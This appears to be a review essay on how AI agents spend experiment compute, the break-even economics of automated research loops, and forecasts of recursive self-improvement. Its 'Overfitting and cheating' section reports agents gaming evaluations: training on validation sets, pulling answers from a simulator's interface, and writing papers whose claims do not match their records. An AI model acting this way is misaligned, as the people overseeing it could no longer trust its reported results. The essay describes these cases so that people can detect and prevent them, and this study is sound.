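*ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues at Salesforce, 2026) looked at how agents use GPUs while they wait for an answer. The team built simulated GPUs that replay the timing and results of recorded training runs, so an eight-hour job still takes eight hours but needs no real GPU. Because the results were already known, the team could work out which runs each question required.

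Across nine tasks and eight models, only 52% of the GPU time went to runs that the answer needed. Unneeded runs took 22%, and the GPUs were idle for the remaining 26%. In the most extreme task, the agent had to choose one of nine optimizers, under a rule that excluded any that trained too slowly. Eight failed this rule within their first half hour, but Opus 5.5 still trained all nine to the end, five times each, along with the baseline. It gave the right answer after 19 hours, compared with 4 hours for a careful schedule. The tokens cost about $2 and the GPUs about $520.

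The GPUs were busy 93% of the time in that run, so a laboratory that monitored only GPU activity would have noticed nothing wrong. In a test with two smaller models, telling agents to keep every GPU busy raised the share of unneeded work from 21% to 26%.

These figures do not show how much compute agents usually waste. Pakhomov and colleagues tried 28 realistic designs, kept nine tasks on which the waste persisted, and dropped twelve because the agents wasted too little. The careful schedules also used information the agents lacked, such as how long some jobs would take.

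The team avoided much of this waste with a program that makes the agent plan before it starts any run. The plan lists which runs the question needs and which early results would make other runs unnecessary. The program then starts and stops the runs, and calls the agent only when a result needs judgement. Across five models it removed 82% of the extra time, though the team had tuned it on the same nine tasks. It worked least well when the agent had not planned when to stop or had badly underestimated how long a job would take.

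TasteVal would not detect all of this waste. Its 40-hour limit counts only time when the GPU is busy, so an agent can leave the GPU idle without penalty until the 120 hours run out. A laboratory pays for reserved GPUs whether or not they are in use. People also leave GPUs idle, for example overnight, so counting idle time could raise or lower the agents' advantage.

### Research without a ready-made score

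More computing power doesn't help an agent that designs poor experiments. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents choose research questions, run experiments and write 117 papers. None of the papers met the standard of a leading conference. When one agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, repeated its eight GPU-based topics on faster H100 chips, its average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10.

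With 24 papers on each kind of chip, a fall of 0.25 is about what chance alone would produce if these scores varied as much as the agent's scores from another reviewer. But the faster chips clearly didn't bring a large improvement. The agent may not have made full use of them. It planned fewer than six experiments per paper, and according to the reviews, 41% of Codex's papers had too little evidence, for example because they used one small dataset or a single seed. These models are older than the best ones in TasteVal, so newer agents may make better use of the hardware.

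TasteVal offers some evidence on newer models. In four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the validation set, so the agent had to build its own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The lower figure understates its ability relative to people, because the experts could see their scores. With only four tasks, the fall could also be due to chance. Opus 4.5, an older model, mostly built its own tests from the training data, and these often predicted the final score badly.

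Two trials in November 2026, the first by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, also tested models on work that is hard to score automatically. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. But models remain weaker at judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. An agent with that weakness could run a search well once someone had chosen the score, but might choose a poor score itself.

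Epoch AI tested models on its own work. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) reported that the two leading models met about two thirds of the requirements on tasks ranging from planning research projects to graphic design. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Few of these tasks resemble an outer loop, so they provide little evidence about how much experiment compute agents save. They provide more evidence about whether an agent could decide what the loop should search for.

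### Overfitting and cheating

An outer loop that keeps whatever scores best will also keep some lucky results. Suppose an agent tests 700 changes that do nothing at all, once each, and keeps any that beat the best score so far. The first change has a one-in-two chance of beating the baseline, the second a one-in-three chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. The expected number of changes kept is

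1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6

Luck alone could therefore produce about six "improvements", and autoresearch kept about 20. The larger model trained faster with these changes, which shows that they helped as a group, but some may have contributed nothing.

In TasteVal, the strongest human experts guarded against this by first measuring how much results varied between identical runs, then ignoring any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the best models, rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. New seeds don't solve the whole problem, because a design can also overfit the validation set. Gallego's final check on a test that the search never used can detect this overfitting, as long as nobody keeps reusing that test.

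The keep-or-discard rule can also cause the agent to miss good designs. If two changes each raise the loss alone but lower it together, the agent will discard the first before it tries the second. Safdar and Saadeldin found that their agent became cautious mainly because of this rule, and that one early idea produced about 80% of its total gain on CIFAR-10.

Cheating is a greater risk with agents than with older searches. A search over layer sizes can only pick layer sizes, whereas an agent that writes code may find a way to raise the score without improving the model. In TasteVal, a third of the submissions that broke the rules had trained on the validation set. One agent in ComputeWise got its answer from the simulator's interface. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, claims did not match the experimental records in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's.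 A loop that used such reports without checking them would favour the agents that made up the best results.

Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the scoring code and the test data out of the agent's reach. Jaffe and Sherburn also had another model inspect every attempt, and manually checked anything it flagged. They found no cheating in the final submissions of the newest models, which they attribute partly to careful task design. Checking for lucky results takes a manageable amount of extra compute. Repeating each of autoresearch's 20 kept changes with five new seeds would take 100 runs, a seventh as many as the original search.

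## At what compute budget does a nested loop pay for itself?

A nested loop saves compute overall when the training it improves uses much more compute than the search. At an efficiency gain of 1.1, the later training has to use at least eleven times as much compute as the search, and more if the gain might not transfer. Search therefore makes sense for laboratories with very large training runs and for methods that many people will reuse.

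### The break-even rule

Let T be the compute that all the later training would take with the old method. As with a single run, an efficiency gain of g saves a share 1 − 1/g of it, but only if the improvement transfers. If p now stands for the probability of transfer, a search that costs S repays itself on average when

S < p × T × (1 − 1/g)

The table gives the largest share of T that the search may cost.

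| Efficiency gain g | Transfer certain (p = 1) | Transfer as likely as not (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 1.1 | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| 1.4 | 29% | 14% |
| 4 | 75% | 38% |

If the compute-efficiency gain from a search falls from 1.4x in proxy runs to 1.1x in the target run, the search can use only about a third of the break-even compute estimated from the proxy runs.

The rule also assumes that a failed transfer does no harm, which is optimistic. HybridNorm, one of the Transformer changes that Tencent tested, broke down about 7% of the way through its larger run. Suppose a gain of 1.1 has an 80% chance of transferring, and a failure wastes 7% of the target run. The search's break-even budget then falls from 7.3% of T to 5.9% (0.8 × 9.1% − 0.2 × 7%).

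Even a small gain can justify a large search if T is large enough. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which corresponds to a g of 1.01. On a run of 10^26 FLOP, or about 70 million H100-hours, that would save 700,000 GPU-hours, while testing a kernel takes seconds or minutes. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule saves compute continuously, and it had been in use for over a year when Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025.

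### How small each trial must be

An inner run as large as the target run uses T of compute by itself. An improvement can't save that much on a single target run, because it saves only a fraction 1 − 1/g of T, which is always less than T. The laboratory can avoid training a second time by keeping the best of its full-size test models. But if it trains N candidates, the best one has to beat a single old-method run with N times the compute, so it needs an efficiency gain above N. Even two candidates would require a gain of more than 2, and few published improvements come close. A loop therefore needs small proxy runs or an improvement that can be used many times.

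How small the proxies must be depends on how many the search needs. Suppose it takes 700 trials to find a gain of 1.11. For one target run to repay them, each trial may cost at most

(1 − 1/1.11) / 700 ≈ 1/7,000 of the target run

If the target run takes 70 million H100-hours, each trial can use at most about 10,000 H100-hours, enough to train a language model with a few billion parameters. The limit falls to about eight seconds on one GPU if the target run takes 16 GPU-hours.

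### Autoresearch repays itself after about 33 runs

Karpathy's autoresearch is close to the second case. VentureBeat reports that a trial typically took five minutes. If each trial used one GPU for that long, the roughly 700 trials would total about 58 GPU-hours, or nearly two and a half days on a single GPU. The reported time is two days, so either that figure is approximate or some trials ended early.

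The saving came on the eight H100 chips that nanochat's *Leaderboard* specifies for its timed runs. Cutting the "time to GPT-2" from 2.02 to 1.80 hours therefore saves

0.22 hours × 8 = 1.76 GPU-hours per run

and the search repays itself after 58.3 / 1.76 ≈ 33 runs. A single larger run would do equally well if the gain held, as long as it would otherwise have taken at least 535 GPU-hours. That is a small training run by current standards.

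This count leaves out the cost of the language model that proposed the changes. Karpathy's *nanochat* notes suggest renting an eight-chip node for around $24 an hour, or $3 per GPU-hour. At that price, the search cost about $175 in GPU time and saves about $5 per run. In TasteVal, the best agent used about $180 of language-model output for every 40 GPU-hours of experiments. At the same ratio of model spending to GPU time, autoresearch would have needed another $265 for the language model, which would raise the break-even point to about 83 runs.

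### VeLO needed far more reuse

If VeLO's meta-training took ten times GPT-3's compute, as Moudgil and colleagues estimate, S is 10 in units of one GPT-3-sized run. With VeLO's claimed fourfold speedup, each such run would save 0.75 of a unit, so break-even would come after 10 / 0.75 ≈ 13 runs. With a 1.1-fold speedup, each run would save only about 0.091 of a unit, and break-even would take 10 / 0.091 ≈ 110 runs.

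The tenfold figure overstates the arithmetic VeLO required but not its chip time, which a laboratory renting the chips would have paid for. Google's real cost may have been lower, since many of its chips would otherwise have been idle.

GPT-3-sized runs serve here only as a unit for measuring compute, since VeLO fell behind ordinary optimizers on models far smaller than GPT-3. The savings would have had to come from small jobs. Suppose each job took one TPU-hour with the old optimizer. At the fourfold speedup, it would take about 4 million jobs to save the 2.9 million TPU-hours used to train VeLO. At a 1.1-fold speedup, it would take 32 million.

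Rezk and colleagues point out that only new tasks count toward break-even, because meta-training has already produced good solutions to the tasks it used. Their tests suggest that even a gain of 1.1 was generous. On ImageNet, VeLO reached the validation target 1.4% sooner than the best hand-designed optimizer, which would put break-even at about 700 GPT-3-sized runs. On jobs where VeLO never reached the target, reusing it would never recover the compute spent on meta-training.

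Meta-training Celo2 took only 4.5 hours on an L40S, a cheaper chip than the H100. A net speedup of 1.1 times on a single 70-hour run of its 1.3-billion-parameter test model would save more than that, at over six H100-hours. Getting any net speedup is harder, because Celo2's steps are slower than Adam's and it must take 1.3 times fewer of them just to finish in the same time.

### Splitting a fixed budget

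So far the size of the search was given. A laboratory with a fixed budget C also has to decide how much of it to spend on search. If it spends S and trains one model with the rest, the model is as good as one trained by the old method with

effective compute = g × (C − S)

More search raises g but leaves less for the run. Suppose g grows as a power of search spending, g = k × S^r. With r = 0.1, for instance, ten times as much search makes training 10^0.1 ≈ 1.26 times as efficient. Effective compute peaks where a slightly larger search would raise g by the same percentage as it shrinks the run:

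r / S = 1 / (C − S), which gives S / C = r / (1 + r)

The best share of compute to use for search doesn't depend on the total budget. A student with 100 GPU-hours and a company with 100 million should both use 9% for search if r is 0.1, a third if r is 0.5, and half if r is 1.

Nobody has measured r well. If one autoresearch trial brings no gain and 700 trials bring a 1.12-fold gain, r is about 0.02 and the best share is under 2%. Industry-wide figures suggest a much higher r. Better algorithms have recently made training about three times as efficient each year, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If experiment compute grew as fast and caused all of the efficiency gains, r would be log 3 / log 4 ≈ 0.8 and the best share would be 44%. Researchers also contributed to those gains, so 0.8 is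 probably too high.

The constant share also depends on the power law, which is a convenient assumption and probably wrong for very small and very large searches. A very small search may find nothing, because a handful of noisy trials can't distinguish a real gain of a few percent from luck. Suppose a search needs at least 1,000 GPU-hours to find anything, after which g = (S / 1,000)^0.1. The laboratory should then do no search until its total budget reaches about 28,500 GPU-hours. At that point the best share jumps from zero to 9%, because a 2,590-hour search brings a gain of 1.1, just enough to make up for the compute it uses.

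At the other end, a search may run out of improvements. Suppose the gain can never exceed 1.4 and 1,000 GPU-hours of search bring half of the possible improvement:

g = 1 + 0.4 × S / (S + 1,000)

The best share then falls as the budget grows.

| Total budget, GPU-hours | Power law, r = 0.1 | Power law with a minimum search of 1,000 GPU-hours | Gain limited to 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.1% | 0% | 7.7% |
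| 100,000 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 1.6% |
| 10,000,000 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.5% |

With the limit, the compute used for search still grows from about 770 GPU-hours at the smallest budget to 52,000 at the largest, but only roughly as the square root of the budget.

The right column depends largely on the search space. The maximum gain was probably small for the early architecture searches, where random choice did nearly as well as more sophisticated methods. An agent that can rewrite any part of the training code has more possible improvements to find, though its best results so far are also modest.

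The smallest search a laboratory can run also depends on how far it has to extrapolate. Testing one change on a ladder of sizes up to 10^22 FLOP takes about 10,000 H100-hours. If one change in 50 works, finding a useful one takes 500,000 H100-hours, and recovering that compute at a gain of 1.1 takes at least 5.5 million H100-hours of later training. A frontier run uses more than ten times that much. A laboratory with a smaller target could stop at a smaller size, but it would still need enough seeds and candidates.

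### Search against a larger training run

The alternative to search is to put the whole budget into a larger run of the old method. A scaling law, which predicts loss from model size and data, shows how much that would achieve. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in their 2022 paper on Chinchilla, a language model:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens, and a run takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. If the laboratory picks the best N and D for each compute budget C, the part of the loss above 1.69 is proportional to C^−0.154. The table applies this to a budget of 10^24 FLOP, with searches that use 5% of it.

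| Choice | Effective compute, FLOP | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1.00 × 10^24 | 1.911 |
| Search finds nothing | 0.95 × 10^24 | 1.913 |
| Search finds a gain of 1.1 | 1.05 × 10^24 | 1.910 |
| Search finds a gain of 1.4 | 1.33 × 10^24 | 1.902 |
| Search finds a gain of 4 | 3.80 × 10^24 | 1.870 |

The scaling law doesn't affect which option is better, because g is already a ratio of compute, but it does show how little a small gain reduces the loss. With a gain of 1.1, the search lowers the loss by 0.0015. Wen, Hall and colleagues ignored any improvement smaller than 0.003 when they tuned their optimizers. A failed search raises the loss by slightly more than a successful one lowers it, so this search lowers the loss on average only if it succeeds more than 55% of the time.

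If the gain is 1.4, the laboratory would have to buy a third more compute and train a model about 14% larger on 17% more text to do as well without search. It may be unable to do this if its cluster is full or it has run out of good text. In that case, it can't choose plain scaling at the same price, so search is more attractive than the table suggests.

The comparison also treats g as fixed, but the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. For a change like that, the same search is worth more to a laboratory with a larger budget. The common reading of the bitter lesson therefore holds for small gains that shrink as compute grows, but not for large gains that increase with it.

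### How laboratories divide their compute

The large AI companies spend far more on research than would be optimal under these simple models. The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI used press reports on documents that investors had seen, which listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research. The $1 billion was only part of the research spending, because the accounts spread it over several years. Epoch assumed two years, and so estimated that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research and $5 billion on all research and development, including training.

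Epoch then estimated the cost of the final runs behind the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of these ranges gives roughly $400 million, most of the $500 million or so it estimated for all the final runs. The spending totals are less certain than they look, because the documents dated from September 2024 and included projections for the last quarter of that year.

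*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeats the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their compute spending when they went public. The last column of the table below is the reciprocal of the final runs' share.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Break-even efficiency gain |
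|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

If OpenAI had put all its R&D compute into the final training runs, they would have been about 10.4 times as large. If only those runs mattered, the other spending was worthwhile only if it made them at least that many times as efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a gain of that size takes a little over two years. The spending could therefore have been worthwhile if OpenAI would otherwise have had to use methods from two years earlier, but not if it could have copied recent ones from its rivals.

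Denain and Wu expected followers to copy, and so to spend a larger share on final runs than a company at the frontier. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40% of the company's final-run compute. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, though that is too low because the R&D total still includes the research on Hailuo.

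A split of compute between search and training can break even without being the best split. Under the power law, spending 90% on search is best only if r is 9, which would mean that ten times as much search makes training a billion times as efficient. No evidence supports a gain anywhere near that large. The companies may be overspending on research, but there are several other explanations.

Much of the spending goes to work other than search, such as producing synthetic training data and training models that the company never releases. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail or wait for someone to look at them. Denain and Wu warn that final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of the computation performed than of the spending.

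Improvements also last for more than one generation of models. If a gain applies equally to M generations, and the company values the same percentage improvement equally in each, the best share becomes

M × r / (1 + M × r)

With r = 0.8 and three generations, this is 71%. The later runs are usually larger too. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. If final runs grow fourfold a year and a gain of 1.1 lasts for this year's run and the next two, T is 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 times this year's run. The gain is then worth nearly twice this year's run, compared with 9% of it if the gain lasts only for this year's run.

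Newer figures separate R&D compute from inference compute, but they don't divide R&D into final training runs and experiments. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's compute was split about equally between R&D and inference in 2025, while R&D had the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI used press reports of Anthropic's projections to estimate that the company's 2025 compute spending was $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). Most of it went to R&D, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

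The closest published figure for loops run by AI agents comes from Anthropic's post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the post estimates that AI-driven research and development took about 12% of the company's AI R&D compute during one week in July 2026, twice as much as safety work. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading company will eventually use 35% of its compute for experiments that AI systems run and another 20% for generating training data.

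### Researchers, delay and inference

The calculations above count little besides training compute, but researchers' time can matter far more in small searches. In TasteVal, a human expert's attempt cost $9,123 and the best agent's cost $282. At those prices, a gain of 1.1 repays the expert's attempt only if later training costs at least $100,000, but it repays the agent's if later training costs about $3,100. This may be the biggest change agents have made for small budgets, since many searches that weren't worth a researcher's week are now worth running.

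Compute is a larger share of spending at a frontier company. Epoch's figures for Anthropic in 2025 imply total expenses of about $9.7 billion, with $6.8 billion for compute and $2.9 billion for everything else, including staff.

A search also takes time, which matters if the target run has to wait for it. When algorithms improve threefold a year, a 1.1-fold gain equals about a month of ordinary progress, and a 1.4-fold gain a little under four months. A laboratory that delays its run by two months to find a 1.1-fold gain would have gained more by spending those months waiting and then copying what others published, provided they published it. Running the search while the previous model is still training avoids the delay, but the two then compete for chips.

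If a nested loop delays a model's release, the lost revenue can exceed the value of the compute saved. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day. If a new model raised revenue by 10%, releasing it a month late would cost about $270 million. A 1.1x gain in compute efficiency on a $500 million training run would save about $45 million.

Inference pushes the other way, because some improvements also make the finished model cheaper to run. If I is the later spending on inference and g_s the efficiency gain in serving users, the rule becomes

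S < p × [T × (1 − 1/g) + I × (1 − 1/g_s)]

OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, more than three times as much as on its final training runs. Making each 1.1 times as efficient would have saved about $164 million on inference and $45 million on training. AlphaEvolve's faster attention kernels, with speedups of up to 32.5%, could help with both. A better optimizer such as Muon doesn't directly reduce inference costs, but a laboratory can use the compute it saves to train a smaller model for longer, and a smaller model is cheaper to serve. A search for smaller or faster models can therefore be worth running even if it saves no training compute.

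## Could nested loops speed up AI progress as a whole?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research, at least at one leading company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's recent rate of improvement at about twice its earlier rate, and METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the increase. Whether such a speedup could sustain itself without more chips is much less certain. That depends largely on how well thinking can replace experiment compute, the compute laboratories use on inner runs for research. Estimates range from very well to not at all.

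### When the loop improves its own designer

The searches described so far end once they find a better method. Karpathy's agent sped up the training of a small language model, but that model was far too weak to do the agent's work. The loop closes when the better method is used to train the next AI researcher, which then looks for an even better method.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call it a self-sustaining acceleration if AI progress keeps getting faster with no growth in human staff or compute. Other writers call roughly the same thing a software intelligence explosion. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so handing all research to AI would start such an acceleration only if AI got better at research faster than the research got harder.

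Cunningham and colleagues measure progress in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model's general ability. They calculate that an acceleration sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual figure is about 9% since coding agents came into use, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. They think the figure has been rising.

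An acceleration could also start and then stall, because agents don't help equally with every part of training. Suppose agents can speed up half of the work in a training run but not the other half. If they make their half ten times as efficient, the whole run becomes only

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8

times as efficient, and no further improvement to that half can raise the figure above 2. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect the biggest gains from AI where results are easy to check. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel is an example.

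### How well can thinking replace experiments?

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input to research can make up for a shortage of another. Economists often use the formula

research output = (½ × E^ρ + ½ × T^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here E is experiment compute and T is thinking, whether people or AI systems do it. Both equal 1 today, and the halves give them equal weight. Suppose AI researchers multiply the thinking by ten while experiment compute stays the same. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and research output becomes

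1 / (½ + ½ × 1/10) ≈ 1.8

With σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and research output becomes

(½ + ½ × √10)² ≈ 4.3

The table extends the calculation to larger amounts of thinking.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no ceiling |

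When σ is below 1, research output has a ceiling that more thinking cannot raise. The ceiling is proportional to experiment compute and also depends on the weights. At σ = 0.5, reducing the weight on experiments from a half to a quarter would raise the ceiling from 2 to 4.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants the most research for its money will use more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. How much more depends on σ:

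ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

If the relative price of compute halves, a company uses 1.4 times as much compute per employee when σ is 0.5, and four times as much when σ is 2. Whitfill and Wu combined estimates of headcount, wages, GPU rental prices and training compute into 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They found that σ was 2.58, which means that thinking can easily replace compute.

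They then tried a model that counts frontier-size experiments instead of raw compute, because a laboratory with larger models may need larger tests. The number of such experiments is the company's research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. This model gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments. With equal weights, ten times the thinking would multiply research output by 4.6 under the raw-compute estimate, but leave it unchanged if σ is zero.

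The results differ because the price of a single operation fell sharply relative to wages, while training runs grew so quickly that the price of a frontier-size experiment rose faster than wages. The companies moved their spending from staff towards compute as operations got cheaper, which is what they would do if compute could replace staff. But if compute is measured in frontier-size experiments, they were spending a growing share of their money on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they had no good replacement for it.

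Whitfill and Wu do not say which model is right. The raw-compute model has better data behind it, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the answer. Their weakest figure is for research compute. It comes from one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, a ratio they applied to every company and year. This assumption holds the number of frontier-size experiments constant, even though the frontier-size model is meant to measure how that number relates to another input. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

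Epoch AI's later analysis suggests that OpenAI used about nine times as much R&D compute outside its final runs as in them. An error of that kind would change only the constant if it were the same every year, but if the ratio shifted over the decade, both estimates of σ could be wrong.

### Does each round of research pay for the next?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI labour could sustain an acceleration with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. He distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much of that work it does per unit of compute. Both have to improve. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, while capability gains alone spread the same chips over more tasks without increasing the total amount of AI labour.

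The acceleration sustains itself if each doubling of cumulative research effort yields more than a doubling of research capacity. Tadepalli expresses this as a return, which must be above 1 for both kinds of progress. For efficiency, he divides the growth rate of AI's efficiency by the growth rate of research staff:

0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

These are logarithmic rates. They mean that AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year while staff numbers grew about 2.4 times.

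Tadepalli bases his estimate for capability on METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he infers that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work it couldn't do before. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to more compute. From these figures, he calculates a capability return of 3.45.

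Both figures are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them, and only the return for capability was above 1 in another 37%. He stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of simulations, and published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten.

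A return only slightly above 1 would speed up progress very gradually. If research output grows in proportion to AI's efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, where r is the return. Suppose the first doubling takes nine months, about the recent pace. Ten doublings make AI roughly a thousand times as efficient.

| Efficiency return | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
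|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.3 | about 2,700 years |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | 6.2 years |
| 2.52 | 0.66 | 2.2 years |

At a steady pace, ten doublings would take 7.5 years. Tadepalli's central estimate is little more than a year shorter, but the two ends of his interval imply very different outcomes.

His model includes the compute that runs the AI researchers but, as he acknowledges, leaves out experiment compute. He also calculates the efficiency return by dividing by staff growth alone, which attributes all the gains to staff even though they used a fast-growing supply of experiment compute to make them.

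Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, allow for this in a similar calculation. They give compute two thirds of the weight in research and people one third, with compute growing at a logarithmic rate of about 1.3 a year. The return falls roughly threefold, to below 1. The same adjustment to Tadepalli's figures gives

⅓ × 0.92 / (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.86) ≈ 0.27

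The calculation begins with a factor of one third because only the thinking grows when the number of chips is fixed. It assumes σ = 1, which imposes no ceiling, so experiment compute could prevent a self-sustaining acceleration even if it never became a hard limit.

### TasteVal's trend in two forecasting models

Choosing experiments better would get more research out of the same chips, but neither Tadepalli nor Ho and Whitfill count this gain separately. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated how much it could add if AI laboratories saw the improvement measured on TasteVal, their test of how well models choose experiments.

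The AI Futures Model is a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario. Its forecasts depend heavily on how quickly AI's research taste improves as its general ability grows. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. The settings that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had at that time implied that taste doubles about every 8 ECI points. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 ECI points since December 2025.

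| Result of 10,000 simulations | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median date of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |

In a taste-only singularity, each doubling of AI's contribution to research comes sooner than the last, purely because AI keeps getting better at choosing experiments.

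Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The extrapolations assume that a trend less than a year old will continue for years, and that the parts of taste TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve just as quickly. They also assume that the multiplier grows as fast in frontier research, where many large experiments run at once, as it does on tasks that use one chip and have quick, reliable scores. Even on TasteVal's tasks, the interval for the doubling runs from 3.1 to 8.8 ECI points, which includes the value of about 8 that Kokotajlo was already using.

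In their calculation with the Cunningham model, self-sustaining progress depends heavily on full automation. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, TasteVal's trend makes progress self-sustaining for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to better researchers. If people still receive a third of the money, the trend does so only for the upper half of those values, and for none of them if experiments take more than about 30% of spending, as they probably do at the large companies today.

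### Measured speedups at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their main evidence of a speedup is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

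With models from all developers included, the speedup is only 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR also guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speedup, but calls this substantially uncertain. Outsiders can't properly check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

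METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's figures that AI alone has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Their most aggressive forecaster had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Such an AI is, roughly, one that a company would rather have on its own than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

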